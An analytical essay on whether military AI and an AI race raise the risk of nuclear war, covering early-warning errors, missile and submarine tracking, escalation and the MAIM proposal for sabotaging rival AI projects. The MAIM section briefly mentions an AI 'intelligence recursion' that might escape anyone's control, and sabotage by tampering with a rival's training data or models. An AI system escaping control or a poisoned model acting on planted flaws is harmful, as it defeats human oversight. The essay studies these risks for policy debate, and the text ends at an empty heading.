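Simon Gass, a former British diplomat, argued in the *Financial Times* in mid-November 2026 that the present resembles 1983. InoSMI, a Russian state-owned site, published a translation under the headline *Мир уже стоял на пороге ядерной войны. Избежать ее помогло только одно* (2026), which means that the world has already stood on the brink of nuclear war and that only one thing saved it. The site also lists the piece under a plainer title, roughly "Europe needs to talk to Russia", which is closer to what Gass argues. The headline of Ananyeva (2026), *Экс-глава британской разведки сделал предупреждение для европейских стран*, on a Russian state broadcaster's site, describes him as a former head of British intelligence, but he chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers and does not run a spy service.

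In the Russian version, Gass argues that mistakes and accidents at a time of high tension may be a greater danger now, as in 1983, than a planned war. Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, says the alliance must be ready for a possible Russian attack within five years, while Russians are convinced that NATO is already fighting them in Ukraine. Each side arms to protect itself, and the other sees that as a threat. Gass wants European governments to put as much effort into preventing a war as into preparing for one. He recalls that Margaret Thatcher spent a whole day in 1983 with experts on the Soviet Union, trying to understand what its leaders believed.

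Gass's account of Europe's relations with Russia is persuasive, but it relies on the more dramatic version of 1983, in which one officer's judgement prevented a Soviet nuclear strike. Miles's research gives good reason to doubt this version. If Soviet leaders were further from war than it suggests, a return to 1983 would be unpleasant but survivable. Gass does not discuss China or artificial intelligence, so his comparison covers only part of the present confrontation.

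Others think the present is worse than 1983 because the restraints have gone. Gass partly agrees, writing that arms control has practically disappeared and that the two sides no longer share an understanding of deterrence. In *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition* (2026), Amy Woolf of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, describes the unwritten rules that governments built up alongside the treaties, above all that nuclear weapons were for the most extreme circumstances only. She sees those rules fading as the nuclear powers rely more on their weapons. For example, Washington and Moscow once mostly kept arms control separate from their other disputes, but Ryabkov has rejected this separation since at least 2023, and China suspended nuclear talks in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions.

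Sergei Karaganov, a Russian foreign-policy scholar who has advised the Kremlin, agrees that an old restraint has weakened. He wrote in 2023 that the West had lost its fear of nuclear war, and that Russia should restore that fear by lowering its threshold for nuclear use and, if necessary, striking targets in Europe. His proposal is not official policy, but Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine moved in the direction he wanted.

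There are reasons to discount some of this. *Lamentations for the New START Treaty are immaterial*, a commentary from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), holds that the treaty's flaws were too deep for its end to be a major blow to global security. The unwritten rules may also be stronger than they look. Woolf proposed in July that the nuclear powers begin by reissuing their old statements about the dangers of nuclear competition. In November the American, Russian and Chinese leaders did something similar in Shenzhen, repeating that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, according to Blinova (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, a Russian state media report. Reagan and Gorbachev first agreed on that statement in 1985, so the leaders of 1983 had no such agreement.

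The historian Niall Ferguson prefers a comparison with the early cold war. He regards the rivalry between the United States and China as a second cold war still in its first years, with China as the senior partner and Russia as the junior one, and Ukraine in the place that Korea had in the first. Biden chose a similar date in October 2022, when he told Democratic donors that the world faced its first direct nuclear threat since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Unlike the comparison with 1983, this one fits China. In the 1950s, as now, one power was arming quickly from a small base, no treaty limited anyone, and governments had yet to learn what their rivals would tolerate. Washington and Moscow set up their direct line only in 1963, after the Cuban crisis had shown the need for it.

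The comparison with the 1950s fits the weapons less well. For much of that decade, the United States could have hoped to destroy most of the Soviet arsenal on the ground, which gave both sides a reason to consider striking first. Russia now has submarines and mobile missiles that no attacker could be sure of finding, and China is acquiring more of both. Today's leaders can also draw on sixty years of experience.

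Some scholars of technology think the cold war is the wrong comparison. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in 2018 that AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine than like a weapon. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University has since argued that countries win contests over such technologies by using them widely, much more than by inventing them first. On that view, people who talk of winning an AI race wrongly assume that it has a finishing line, as the race to build the atomic bomb did. China's government also rejects the cold-war comparison, for its own reasons, and regularly accuses Washington of a "cold war mentality".

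AI is also much harder to monitor than a missile force. American aircraft collected fallout from the first Soviet atomic test within days, and satellites have counted silos since the 1960s. The Federation of American Scientists thinks satellites could verify launchers even under a treaty without inspectors. A satellite can find a data centre, but it cannot show what the computers inside are running, or whether an air force has connected the resulting system to its warning radars. A country may not know how capable its own latest system is until months after training it. Limits on warheads worked because each side could see roughly when the other had exceeded them. No government has yet proposed a limit on military AI that its rivals could check in the same way.

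This is a strong objection to treating AI as the modern equivalent of nuclear weapons. It matters less for the narrower danger of escalation, because nuclear weapons still exist and the people who guard them will increasingly use AI to interpret events.

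## How military AI could weaken or strengthen nuclear deterrence: the theory

Nuclear deterrence works when a government refrains from attacking because it expects unbearable retaliation. Its rival must have a second-strike capability, meaning it can retaliate even after a nuclear attack, and leaders on both sides must read events correctly. AI could strengthen or weaken either condition, but there is very little evidence so far. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026), a political scientist who worked on emerging technologies at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, writes that armed forces have begun to bring AI into nuclear systems too recently for anyone to measure the effect. Specialists have instead worked out pathways, or chains of events that lead from a new AI system to a nuclear crisis, each of which can be interrupted at several points.

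The pathway familiar from films, in which a machine launches nuclear weapons by itself, is probably the least likely. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) gives several reasons. A machine has no past nuclear wars to learn from, and an enemy could feed it false data. Political leaders, especially authoritarian ones, are unwilling to give up their most important decision, although by some accounts the Soviet Perimeter system was an exception. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, can order a launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI project requests published by the Chinese armed forces found none about nuclear decisions, though a secret project would be unlikely to appear among them.

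Scharre and Depp (2026) find in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear operations are "taking a back seat" while the Pentagon adopts AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. The more plausible dangers therefore come from AI's effects on the information and weapons surrounding nuclear decisions that people still make.

### Errors in early warning

Gliding missiles such as Russia's Avangard are hardly faster than ordinary intercontinental missiles, but they can steer around sensors, so a defender sees them late. AI Frontiers estimates that governments have traditionally had roughly 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and choose a response, and that such weapons will cut this to under ten. A government with so little time will want software that recognises a launch sooner than its officers can. Modern software of this kind learns from examples, but no one has a dataset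 of real nuclear attacks. As Horowitz points out, engineers would have to train it on simulated attacks, so it would learn what its designers imagined an attack would look like.

Such software would be least reliable in a crisis, when forces disperse, aircraft fly unusual routes and little resembles peacetime. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) names the difference between peacetime and crisis data as one of the key obstacles to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. An enemy could also hack the software, or show its sensors something that looks like an attack. The error would cause harm only if someone believed it, which could happen if a government trusted the system enough to cut the number of watch officers, or if the remaining officers developed automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement or other evidence. Petrov doubted his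 alarm partly because the satellites were new, and an officer whose system had been right for ten years would have less reason to doubt an alarm.

There are good replies to this. Armed forces test their critical systems strictly, and Horowitz reports that the difficulty of fully validating AI is a main obstacle to its adoption by the American forces. He asks why a military would completely automate its early warning when it has every reason to want control over its most destructive weapons. Software might also prevent some of the mistakes that tired or badly trained people make. If it recognised a launch sooner, leaders would have longer to think. In a study for NTI, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) list improved confidence in warnings among the opportunities that commercial technology offers.

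The extra time could matter a good deal. Soviet leaders in 1983 had perhaps ten minutes to decide, so two more minutes would have given them 20% longer. But the time would help only if leaders used it to check the alarm, and they could equally use it to prepare to fire.

### A worked example of a false alarm

How much an alarm should worry anyone depends on the machine and also on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. An invented example makes this clearer. Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Let *p* be the chance of an attack on a given day, *d* the share of attacks that the system detects, and *f* the chance of a false alarm on a day without an attack. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

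chance that an alarm is real = (*p* × *d*) ÷ (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

If the daily chance of attack is one in a million, a million days would include about one attack and about 1,000 false alarms, so about 0.1 per cent of alarms would be real. If leaders think the daily chance is one in 1,000, they expect about 990 detected attacks and 999 false alarms over the same period, so they will think any alarm has roughly a 50 per cent chance of being real. The table also shows an improved system that gives a tenth as many false alarms.

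| Leaders' estimate of the daily chance of attack | Chance an alarm is real, with a false alarm on one day in 1,000 | Chance an alarm is real, with a false alarm on one day in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | about 0.1% | about 1% |
| One in 1,000 | about 50% | about 91% |

In a tense year such as 1983, the first row can turn into the second without any change in the machine. The leaders' estimate may also be wrong. If the true chance is still one in a million, an alarm from the original system is still false 999 times in 1,000, but the people who receive it now think it may well be real. RYaN was dangerous in this respect, because its reports could raise the figure that leaders had in mind when an alarm came from somewhere else. (One in 1,000 a day amounts to about a 31 per cent chance of attack in a year. There is no good evidence that Soviet leaders feared an attack that much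 throughout 1983, but a frightened government might do so for a week.)

The improved system gives a false alarm about once every 27 years, compared with about once every three years for the original, so it creates fewer chances of disaster. Its less obvious drawback is that leaders will believe its rare alarms more readily. If a government will fire once it thinks an attack is at least 75 per cent likely, then in the tense period even a false alarm from the improved system is enough to make it fire, whereas a single alarm from the original never is.

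This is an argument for adding a second, independent source, not for keeping bad sensors. In quiet times even the improved system's alarms are nearly always false, and leaders who remember this will wait. If a radar as accurate as the original system should also have seen the attack but shows nothing, the 50 per cent falls to about 1 per cent, and the 91 per cent to about 9. NORAD's officers made such a check in 1979. A single AI program interpreting both the satellites and the radars could weaken this check, because one flaw might affect both readings.

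The example also assumes that false alarms are as rare in a crisis as in peacetime. Software trained on simulated attacks may well give more false alarms when forces are behaving strangely. The true figure would then be below 91 per cent, but leaders could not easily tell by how much.

### Tracking missiles and submarines

AI can help a country protect its weapons by improving warning, but it can also help a rival track and destroy them. Paul Bracken, an emeritus professor at Yale who has written about nuclear strategy since the cold war, is among those most alarmed by better tracking. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, expects the next 15 years to become "intrinsically more dangerous", perhaps unacceptably so, whatever policies governments choose. One of his main reasons is that AI makes it possible to follow targets that survive by moving or hiding, including aircraft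 carriers, submarines, groups of leaders and many missiles.

He compares this to the apps that American car insurers offer in exchange for a discount. The app combines a phone's location data with other signals, and from these the insurer learns the customer's habits and can tell whether a teenager is driving. An intelligence service could track a missile launcher in a similar way. Bracken (2020), in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, calls this "high touch" reconnaissance. Drones, satellites, hacked computers, security cameras and informers each make frequent, unnoticed contact with the target, whereas in the cold war a satellite passed overhead occasionally. No single sensor would be enough today either, but AI could direct the sensors, extract a location from the data they collect and pass it to a fast missile.

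The danger develops as one side improves its tracking and adds accurate conventional or nuclear missiles and cyberattacks on its rival's command network. The rival begins to doubt that its weapons would survive, so it builds more of them, loosens control over them, or plans to fire early. Bracken thinks this could bring back a plausible threat of a first strike "in a way not seen since the 1980s". He recalls that the earlier fear also came from several technologies combined. They gave the United States a first-strike capability only in theory, but that was enough to cause paranoia and dangerous operating practices in Moscow.

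In 2020 he also suggested that a forecast doubling of China's arsenal might reflect Beijing's understanding of the new search technology. By the Pentagon's count, the arsenal has since nearly tripled. This growth is consistent with his suggestion, but other motives could explain it equally well, including fear of American missile defence and a wish for higher standing.

Bracken is particularly worried about dispersal, in which a country sends its mobile missiles out of their bases during a crisis. He writes that no country has ever dispersed all its mobile missiles. A government might do so to protect them or to show it was willing to risk war. During the Cuban crisis of 1962, the United States did not know where the Soviet missiles in Europe were, so a Soviet dispersal there would have given it little to aim at. A modern rival might be able to track each launcher and decide to destroy it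 with conventional weapons before it could fire, so dispersing the missiles could provoke an attack on them.

Submarines are harder to find than trucks. Horowitz says a navy could place sensors at chokepoints, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and use AI to pick out a passing submarine. Software could also combine sonar with readings from instruments that detect the magnetic disturbance from a steel hull, and with satellite radar scans for faint wakes. But Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, gave reasons for doubt in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a podcast and careers organisation. Radar barely penetrates seawater, and the ocean covers tens of millions of square miles and is getting noisier while submarines get quieter. Nuclear submarines are so hard to hear that they have sometimes collided with each other.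 A defender can also mislead the search by playing recordings of a submarine from an underwater loudspeaker.

An attacker that finds a weapon must still destroy it. Horowitz points out that the attacker would have to follow every launcher at once, pass the locations to its own forces and get missiles to the targets, by which time the launchers would have moved. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country has 100 launchers and its enemy has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 100 is only about 37 per cent. At 95 per cent for each launcher, it falls below 1 per cent. A single surviving submarine would be enough to make the attack fail, since it can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

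AI may also make it easier for states to hide their nuclear forces. Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, was among those who warned in a World Economic Forum article (2018) that autonomous systems could make a catastrophic war more likely without killing anyone, because a system able to see everything might convince a rival that its own means of retaliation were at risk. Geist has since argued that AI may help deception more than detection. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes his idea of a "fog of war machine", which would leave both sides too uncertain to attempt a disarming strike.

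The sceptics are probably right that no major power will soon be able to disarm another with confidence, unless one country gains a very large lead in AI. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks such a lead could be enough. But Bracken's argument applies even if a disarming strike is impossible because, as with the Pershing II, a mistaken belief that it is possible would be enough. A government that overestimates how well its rival can track its missiles may disperse them or move to launch on warning just as readily as one that has judged the threat correctly. Overestimating is easy because a rival's software is so hard to monitor.

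### Uncrewed weapons and faster wars

One way to protect a small nuclear force is to put it on uncrewed vehicles, which never have to return to base to relieve a crew. An uncrewed submarine could in theory stay at sea for years, and an uncrewed bomber that refuelled in the air could stay up for weeks. But if a fault occurred in a crisis, nobody would be on board to notice it. Russia has gone furthest with its Poseidon torpedo, and Horowitz notes that Russian sources have also discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. The United States decided against such bombers. In 2016 Robin Rand, the general in charge of its bombers, said of the future B-21 that he liked "the man in the loop".

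Such vehicles could help stability by making a country with few warheads worry less about losing its whole force on the ground. Horowitz thinks most governments will still refuse to build them, because they value control over nuclear weapons above almost everything else. He admits that Russia is a large exception.

AI could also put pressure on nuclear decisions by speeding up conventional war. Armed forces want AI partly so that they can observe, decide and strike before the enemy does. A government that expects to fight such an opponent may fear losing its army or its leaders before it has had time to consider using nuclear weapons. That fear makes launch on warning more attractive, along with pre-delegation, which means authorising lower commanders in advance to fire under certain conditions. Both policies save time, but they do so by removing opportunities to discover a mistake.

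An obvious objection is that nuclear war plans already assume that a conventional war is going badly and that time is short. AI Frontiers adds that nuclear forces have little use for fast software because most of their targets are large and chosen in advance, whereas conventional forces must find small targets in changing surroundings. This argument is persuasive about the weapons but less so about the people, since short deadlines affect them whatever the target is. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials proposed some of their most dangerous options in the first days and later dropped them. In a crisis lasting a few minutes, officials would have no time to reconsider their first ideas.

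### Entanglement and provocation by outsiders

Nuclear and conventional forces are entangled when they share sensors, bases or networks, so that an attack on one threatens the other. Entanglement could turn a conventional war into a nuclear crisis without anyone intending it, a problem James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment set out in 2018. American early-warning satellites, for example, watch for nuclear missiles but also detect conventional ones and help missile defences intercept them. An enemy might attack the satellites to protect its conventional missiles. If Washington took this as preparation for a nuclear strike, the result would be inadvertent escalation. China's DF-26 missile can carry either type of warhead, so an American strike on launchers that threatened aircraft carriers might also destroy part of China's nuclear force.

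AI could make such mistakes more likely by speeding up the choice of targets. In the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets, according to AI Frontiers, and used AI to help sort through them. In a war with a nuclear power, a list that long could easily include a radar or command post that also served nuclear forces, and the officers approving it would have little time to find out. Software could check every target against a list of forbidden ones, probably more reliably than a tired officer. But the attacker would need to know which sites have a nuclear role, which defenders usually keep secret.

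Horowitz is more cautious about this than about most of the pathways. He doubts that even a rapid conventional defeat would undermine deterrence, but says shared command networks could complicate this reasoning because they might put nuclear systems at risk in a purely conventional war. Ukraine's drone attacks on Russian early-warning radars have not caused a nuclear response, which is somewhat reassuring. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and Moscow would probably take the loss of a radar more seriously if American missiles had destroyed it.

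The attack, or the appearance of one, could also come from a third party. During the cold war, strategists worried about catalytic war, in which a small nuclear power would deliberately start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. It never happened, but Johnson (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, argues that new technology has made it more plausible. A third state or a non-state group could use AI to break into a warning network or to spread convincing false information during a crisis. Leaders with too little time and too much data would then judge by instinct.

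Johnson's example is from 2016, when a website called AWD News invented a story that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, replied on Twitter that his country was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry then said the story was fictitious, and nothing further came of it. The case shows how easily a senior official can fall for a crude forgery, but posting an angry reply is a much smaller step than launching a nuclear weapon. Johnson thinks an attack on a warning network would probably be beyond less sophisticated groups, though he expects AI to make it easier.

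A forger might not need to imitate an attack, though. In the worked example, an alarm became believable when leaders raised their estimate of the danger from one in a million to one in 1,000. A fake speech or mobilisation order could raise their estimate that much, and they would then believe an ordinary false alarm a few days later.

### Distorted advice to leaders

In all these pathways, a person has to interpret a machine's output. Slovic and Lin (2026) focus on that person in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Paul Slovic is a psychologist known for his work on how people perceive risk, and Herbert Lin studies cyber policy at Stanford University. They argue that AI could contribute to a nuclear war just by worsening the ordinary weaknesses of human judgement, even if it never launches a weapon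 or recommends launching one.

The weakness that concerns them most is psychic numbing, the failure of feeling to keep pace with the number of victims. They describe an experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults read about a winnable ground war with Iran. In the scenario, a nuclear strike on a large city would end the war sooner and save American soldiers. Among participants told that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 per cent supported it. Among those told it would kill two million, support was only four percentage points lower, at 27.6 per cent.

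The researchers then showed everyone both strikes side by side. Support for the larger one fell to 5.1 per cent, but support for using one or the other rose to 40 per cent, because the smaller strike now seemed moderate. Slovic and Lin conclude that the range of options can itself make nuclear use more acceptable, and they apply this to the Pentagon's plan to give the president more options. The comparison must have raised support for the smaller strike only slightly, from 31.6 per cent when it stood alone to about 35 per cent.

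The participants had accurate casualty figures. Slovic and Lin take this to mean that better information will not by itself produce better decisions, and that AI could make things worse by delivering warnings, images and interpretations faster than anyone can absorb them. In one hypothetical case, AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, but a worried official interprets the movement as possible preparation for something worse.

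Military AI will sometimes make mistakes. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an American report from the spring of 2026 that wrongly stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to *Experts warn of AI warfare risk* (Ruberry, 2026), a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and American forces then prepared to intercept the ship.

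Others think leaders need more help from machines. A decision-support system is software that sorts information or proposes options while a person formally makes the decision. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* suggests that a president facing an attack warning could benefit from one, because the list of strikes prepared in advance is inherently limited. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) opposes reducing the human role in launch decisions but wants the Pentagon to use language models to study how conflicts escalate.

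Peters's proposal looks safer, since officials could do this work in peacetime and argue about the results. Producing new options during an attack is riskier if the experiment is any guide, because a president might approve a strike mainly because it was less terrible than the one listed beside it. But the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake and no AI advising them. The experiment provides evidence of numbing, but it did not test the link to AI.

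### Overconfidence, the trust gap and calibration

Most of these disagreements depend on how much people will trust the machines, which is the basis of Horowitz's framework. He compares how well a technology works over its lifetime with how well its users think it works. Both usually rise in the long run, but rarely together, and he divides the process into three periods.

1. In the period of overconfidence, users think the technology works better than it does. They adopt it too eagerly and stop looking for its errors, so automation bias is most likely. A driver who follows a phone's directions off a bridge has made this mistake.
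2. In the trust gap, accidents or disappointment have lowered expectations while the technology has continued to improve. Users now trust it too little. Union generals in the American Civil War, for instance, preferred old muzzle-loading rifles to better ones that were already available.
3. In the period of calibration, experience and training have brought expectations into line with performance.

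He considers overconfidence the most dangerous for strategic stability. The invented warning system helps to explain why. Suppose it gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, but its makers have persuaded the government that the rate is one day in 10,000. In a tense period, leaders will think an alarm 91 per cent likely to be real, when the true rate and their own estimate of the danger imply 50 per cent. In a trust gap, leaders make the opposite error, still assuming a rate of one day in 1,000 after the system has improved to one in 10,000.

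Too little trust is also a problem, since a government might reject software that would have identified a false alarm. But Horowitz thinks a small trust gap may be useful in early warning as a hedge against automation bias.

Steady progress in AI may therefore be riskier than very fast or very slow progress. If AI improves quickly, it may become reliable before armed forces depend on it. If it improves slowly, they will probably decide that it isn't ready. The danger is greatest in between, when armed forces are enthusiastic enough to put a system into service but its safety problems remain. Training can shorten that period. Horowitz and his colleague Lauren Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to overrate it. Horowitz concedes that not every technology goes through all three periods.

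How much risk a state will take also depends on its confidence in its second strike. A government that is sure of retaliating can afford to wait for a reliable system, or to do without one. A government that expects to lose its weapons or its leaders in the first minutes has a reason to accept a fast system with known faults. From this Horowitz derives different predictions for different countries:

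- The United States trusts its second strike, so it should keep older, less automated methods for warning and launch. Its senior officials have indeed shown little enthusiasm for AI in these areas.
- Russia sees itself as weaker in conventional forces and may have to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. This would explain its interest in uncrewed submarines and bombers.
- North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, see themselves as highly vulnerable and should find automation more tempting than the others do.

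Authoritarian leaders may be more tempted to automate nuclear launches. A dictator who does not trust his officers could see software as a way to ensure that nobody disobeys an order to fire. But he also wants to make the decision himself, so he might accept a machine that carries out orders and reject one that can act without him.

The Soviet Union of the early 1980s fits the theory fairly well, because it doubted its second strike, adopted launch on warning and built Perimeter. Today's Russia fits less well. Its submarines and mobile missiles should give it considerable confidence in its second strike, so Horowitz has to rely on its conventional weakness to explain Poseidon. This reasoning may be circular, because outsiders cannot observe a government's confidence directly and may infer it from the weapons they are trying to explain. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) also uses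 Russia to question the assumption that the threat of mutual destruction makes every government cautious in the same way.

Horowitz makes no specific prediction for China, but his reasoning suggests that its new silos and submarines should make it less inclined to take risks with AI, while American progress in tracking them and in missile defence should make it more inclined to do so. The United States could therefore cause other countries to use AI carelessly in their nuclear forces even if it used AI very carefully in its own. The weaker powers may not yet feel this pressure. Bracken wrote in 2020 that Pakistan and North Korea had been slow to understand how exposed their mobile missiles were becoming, but that they would understand at some point.

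## Whether a race for advanced AI could itself provoke an attack

A government might go to war over an AI system that no army has yet used, because it expects a rival's research to produce something nobody could later resist. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Superintelligence would be far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* defines it more narrowly, as a system far better than people in every field that matters strategically.

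The fear that a race could provoke an attack depends on AI taking over AI research. Progress might then become so fast that a lead of a few months became impossible to close. The leading state could use its AI to design cyberweapons, drones and missile defences, and perhaps a way to neutralise its rivals' nuclear weapons. The rivals could not rely on a promise that it would use this power with restraint. Because they would keep getting weaker relative to the leader, they might prefer sabotage or even war now to submission later.

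Attacking a rival to stop it from gaining a lead in AI would be preventive war, which means attacking now to avoid facing a stronger enemy later. Governments have reasoned this way about nuclear weapons. American officials sounded out Moscow in 1963 about joint action against China's nuclear programme, and in 1969 the Soviet Union considered bombing Chinese nuclear sites. Neither country attacked, but Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

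A simple inequality shows what a government would have to believe. Let *q* be the chance that the rival's project leads to domination if nobody interferes, *s* the chance that an attack would stop this for good, *D* the harm of being dominated, and *C* the expected cost of attacking, including retaliation. Attacking looks worthwhile when

*q* × *s* × *D* > *C*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival's domination would cause 100 units of harm, and that bombing its data centres carries a 10 per cent chance of an equally harmful nuclear war. The expected harm of bombing is then at least 10 units. If bombing has an even chance of stopping the project for good, it would be justified only if leaders thought domination more than 20 per cent likely. If the rival would probably rebuild, and the chance of stopping the project is only 10 per cent, even certainty of domination would not justify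 bombing. But secret sabotage with the same 10 per cent chance of success and an expected harm of only 1 unit would look worthwhile once the likelihood of domination passed 10 per cent. A race could therefore lead to sabotage long before there was a good reason for war.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that no great power would let a rival take sole control of superintelligence, and that any state that tried could expect others to sabotage its project first. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the cold war. Dan Hendrycks, director of the US-based Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, a company that prepares training data.

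The sabotage would become more severe in steps:

1. Intelligence agencies spy on the rival's AI projects to learn how far they have got and what to target.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly tamper with the training data, the model or the supply of chips, so that the finished system disappoints.
3. Open cyberattacks shut down a data centre's cooling or its power supply.
4. Missiles or aircraft destroy data centres, a step that the three authors think is probably unnecessary.
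5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

MAIM is mainly meant to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. Besides giving its owner a decisive lead, a recursion might produce a system that nobody could control, which would threaten the owner's allies as well. The idea of bombing a data centre is older than MAIM. According to *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, the institute's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, proposed it in 2023 as a way to enforce an international ban.

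Hendrycks and his co-authors present MAIM partly as a prediction and partly as advice. They think sabotage is likely in any case, so governments should make it more predictable. They advise governments to explain which activities would provoke sabotage, let rivals inspect their projects, and build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill few civilians. They also advise against protecting the data centres so heavily that rivals see the defences as preparation for a bid for dominance.

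### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Mutual assured destruction threatens punishment after an attack, whereas Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is meant to stop a project before it succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM with American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is apt but not very reassuring. Those efforts included the Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and had escalated to overt air strikes by June 2025. The United States and Iran were at war the following year, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

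A government that wants to stop a rival's AI project in time has to know how far the project has got. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives the most detailed reasons to doubt that governments can know this. Spies and satellites can follow chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms and more efficient use of data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that had needed much less computing than its American rivals, and senior American policymakers admitted that it had surprised them. A government could just as easily overestimate a rival's progress. Arnold imagines the United States seeing China stockpile advanced chips and concluding that China was close to superintelligence, when it was only preparing a national cloud service.

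A large data centre could be evidence of a bid for dominance or just of heavy chatbot use. Soviet officers who counted blood drives as possible signs of war preparations faced the same ambiguity. Arnold adds that a rival would need to watch at least a dozen American laboratories, and that a spy who learns how close the other side has come may also learn how to catch up. He fears a spiral in which each side expects the other to attack on suspicion and so considers attacking first.

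Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is a fair defence of their proposal, but in making it they concede that the danger is real. They suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models.

There is no agreed test for when AI research becomes intolerable, whereas nuclear powers know what a nuclear explosion is. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the recursion as a threshold. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's critique, objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months or years, and that inspections would allow governments to agree on earlier thresholds. They also deny that a threshold has to be exact.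 They note that American generals have indicated a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, though nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be.

That example also counts against them. An open cyberattack on the power supply of an American data centre, the third step in MAIM, might be what the generals had in mind. It could cause inadvertent escalation, because the attacker would consider it a limited act against one AI project, while Washington might see it as an attack on its electricity grid.

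The case that sabotage is physically possible is stronger. Frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that companies cannot easily put them underground. Many laboratories guard their secrets poorly, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile enough for a powerful state to block it for months or years. But destroying a data centre does not destroy the knowledge of how to train a model, and copies of the model may survive elsewhere. Iraq responded to Israel's 1981 raid on its nuclear reactor by starting a larger, secret programme.

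Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND Corporation commentary, argue that a state that gives up its project under threat loses about as much as it would in an attack, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe that a state would continue no matter what if it expected a firm response. Even if one did, they argue, the threat would push it towards less risky methods and force it to spend money on protection. A delay would also be useful if governments used the time to negotiate, but only a long delay makes much difference to the inequality above.

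Hendrycks and Khoja's defence of MAIM is weakest on retaliation. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that states could reliably identify a saboteur or retaliate as nuclear deterrence requires. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither, since sabotage can stop a project whether or not anyone knows who did it. That is true, but it does not settle how the victim will respond, and a victim that cannot identify the attacker may blame the wrong state. If Russia secretly damaged an American data centre, Washington might well suspect China.

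No great power has bombed another's nuclear programme since the Second World War, although the United States and the Soviet Union both considered it. Fear of retaliation is an obvious reason for this restraint, and it would also discourage attacks on data centres in the United States or China. It would do much less to discourage someone from corrupting a file, because engineers might mistake the damage for an ordinary fault.

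Analysts also disagree about whether data centres should be easy to attack. Many cold-war strategists wanted missiles protected, so that nobody gained by striking first, and cities exposed, so that nobody could expect to win. MAIM treats data centres like cities, while Karl Mueller of RAND treats them more like missiles. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he lists three ways to prevent an attack on an AI project: protect it well enough that the attack would probably fail, threaten retaliation, or offer the rival something, such as shared technology, that makes peace more attractive. Protection makes an attack less tempting, but a fearful rival may see it as evidence of a bid for dominance and attack before the work is finished.

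### The dispute over whether a lead would be decisive

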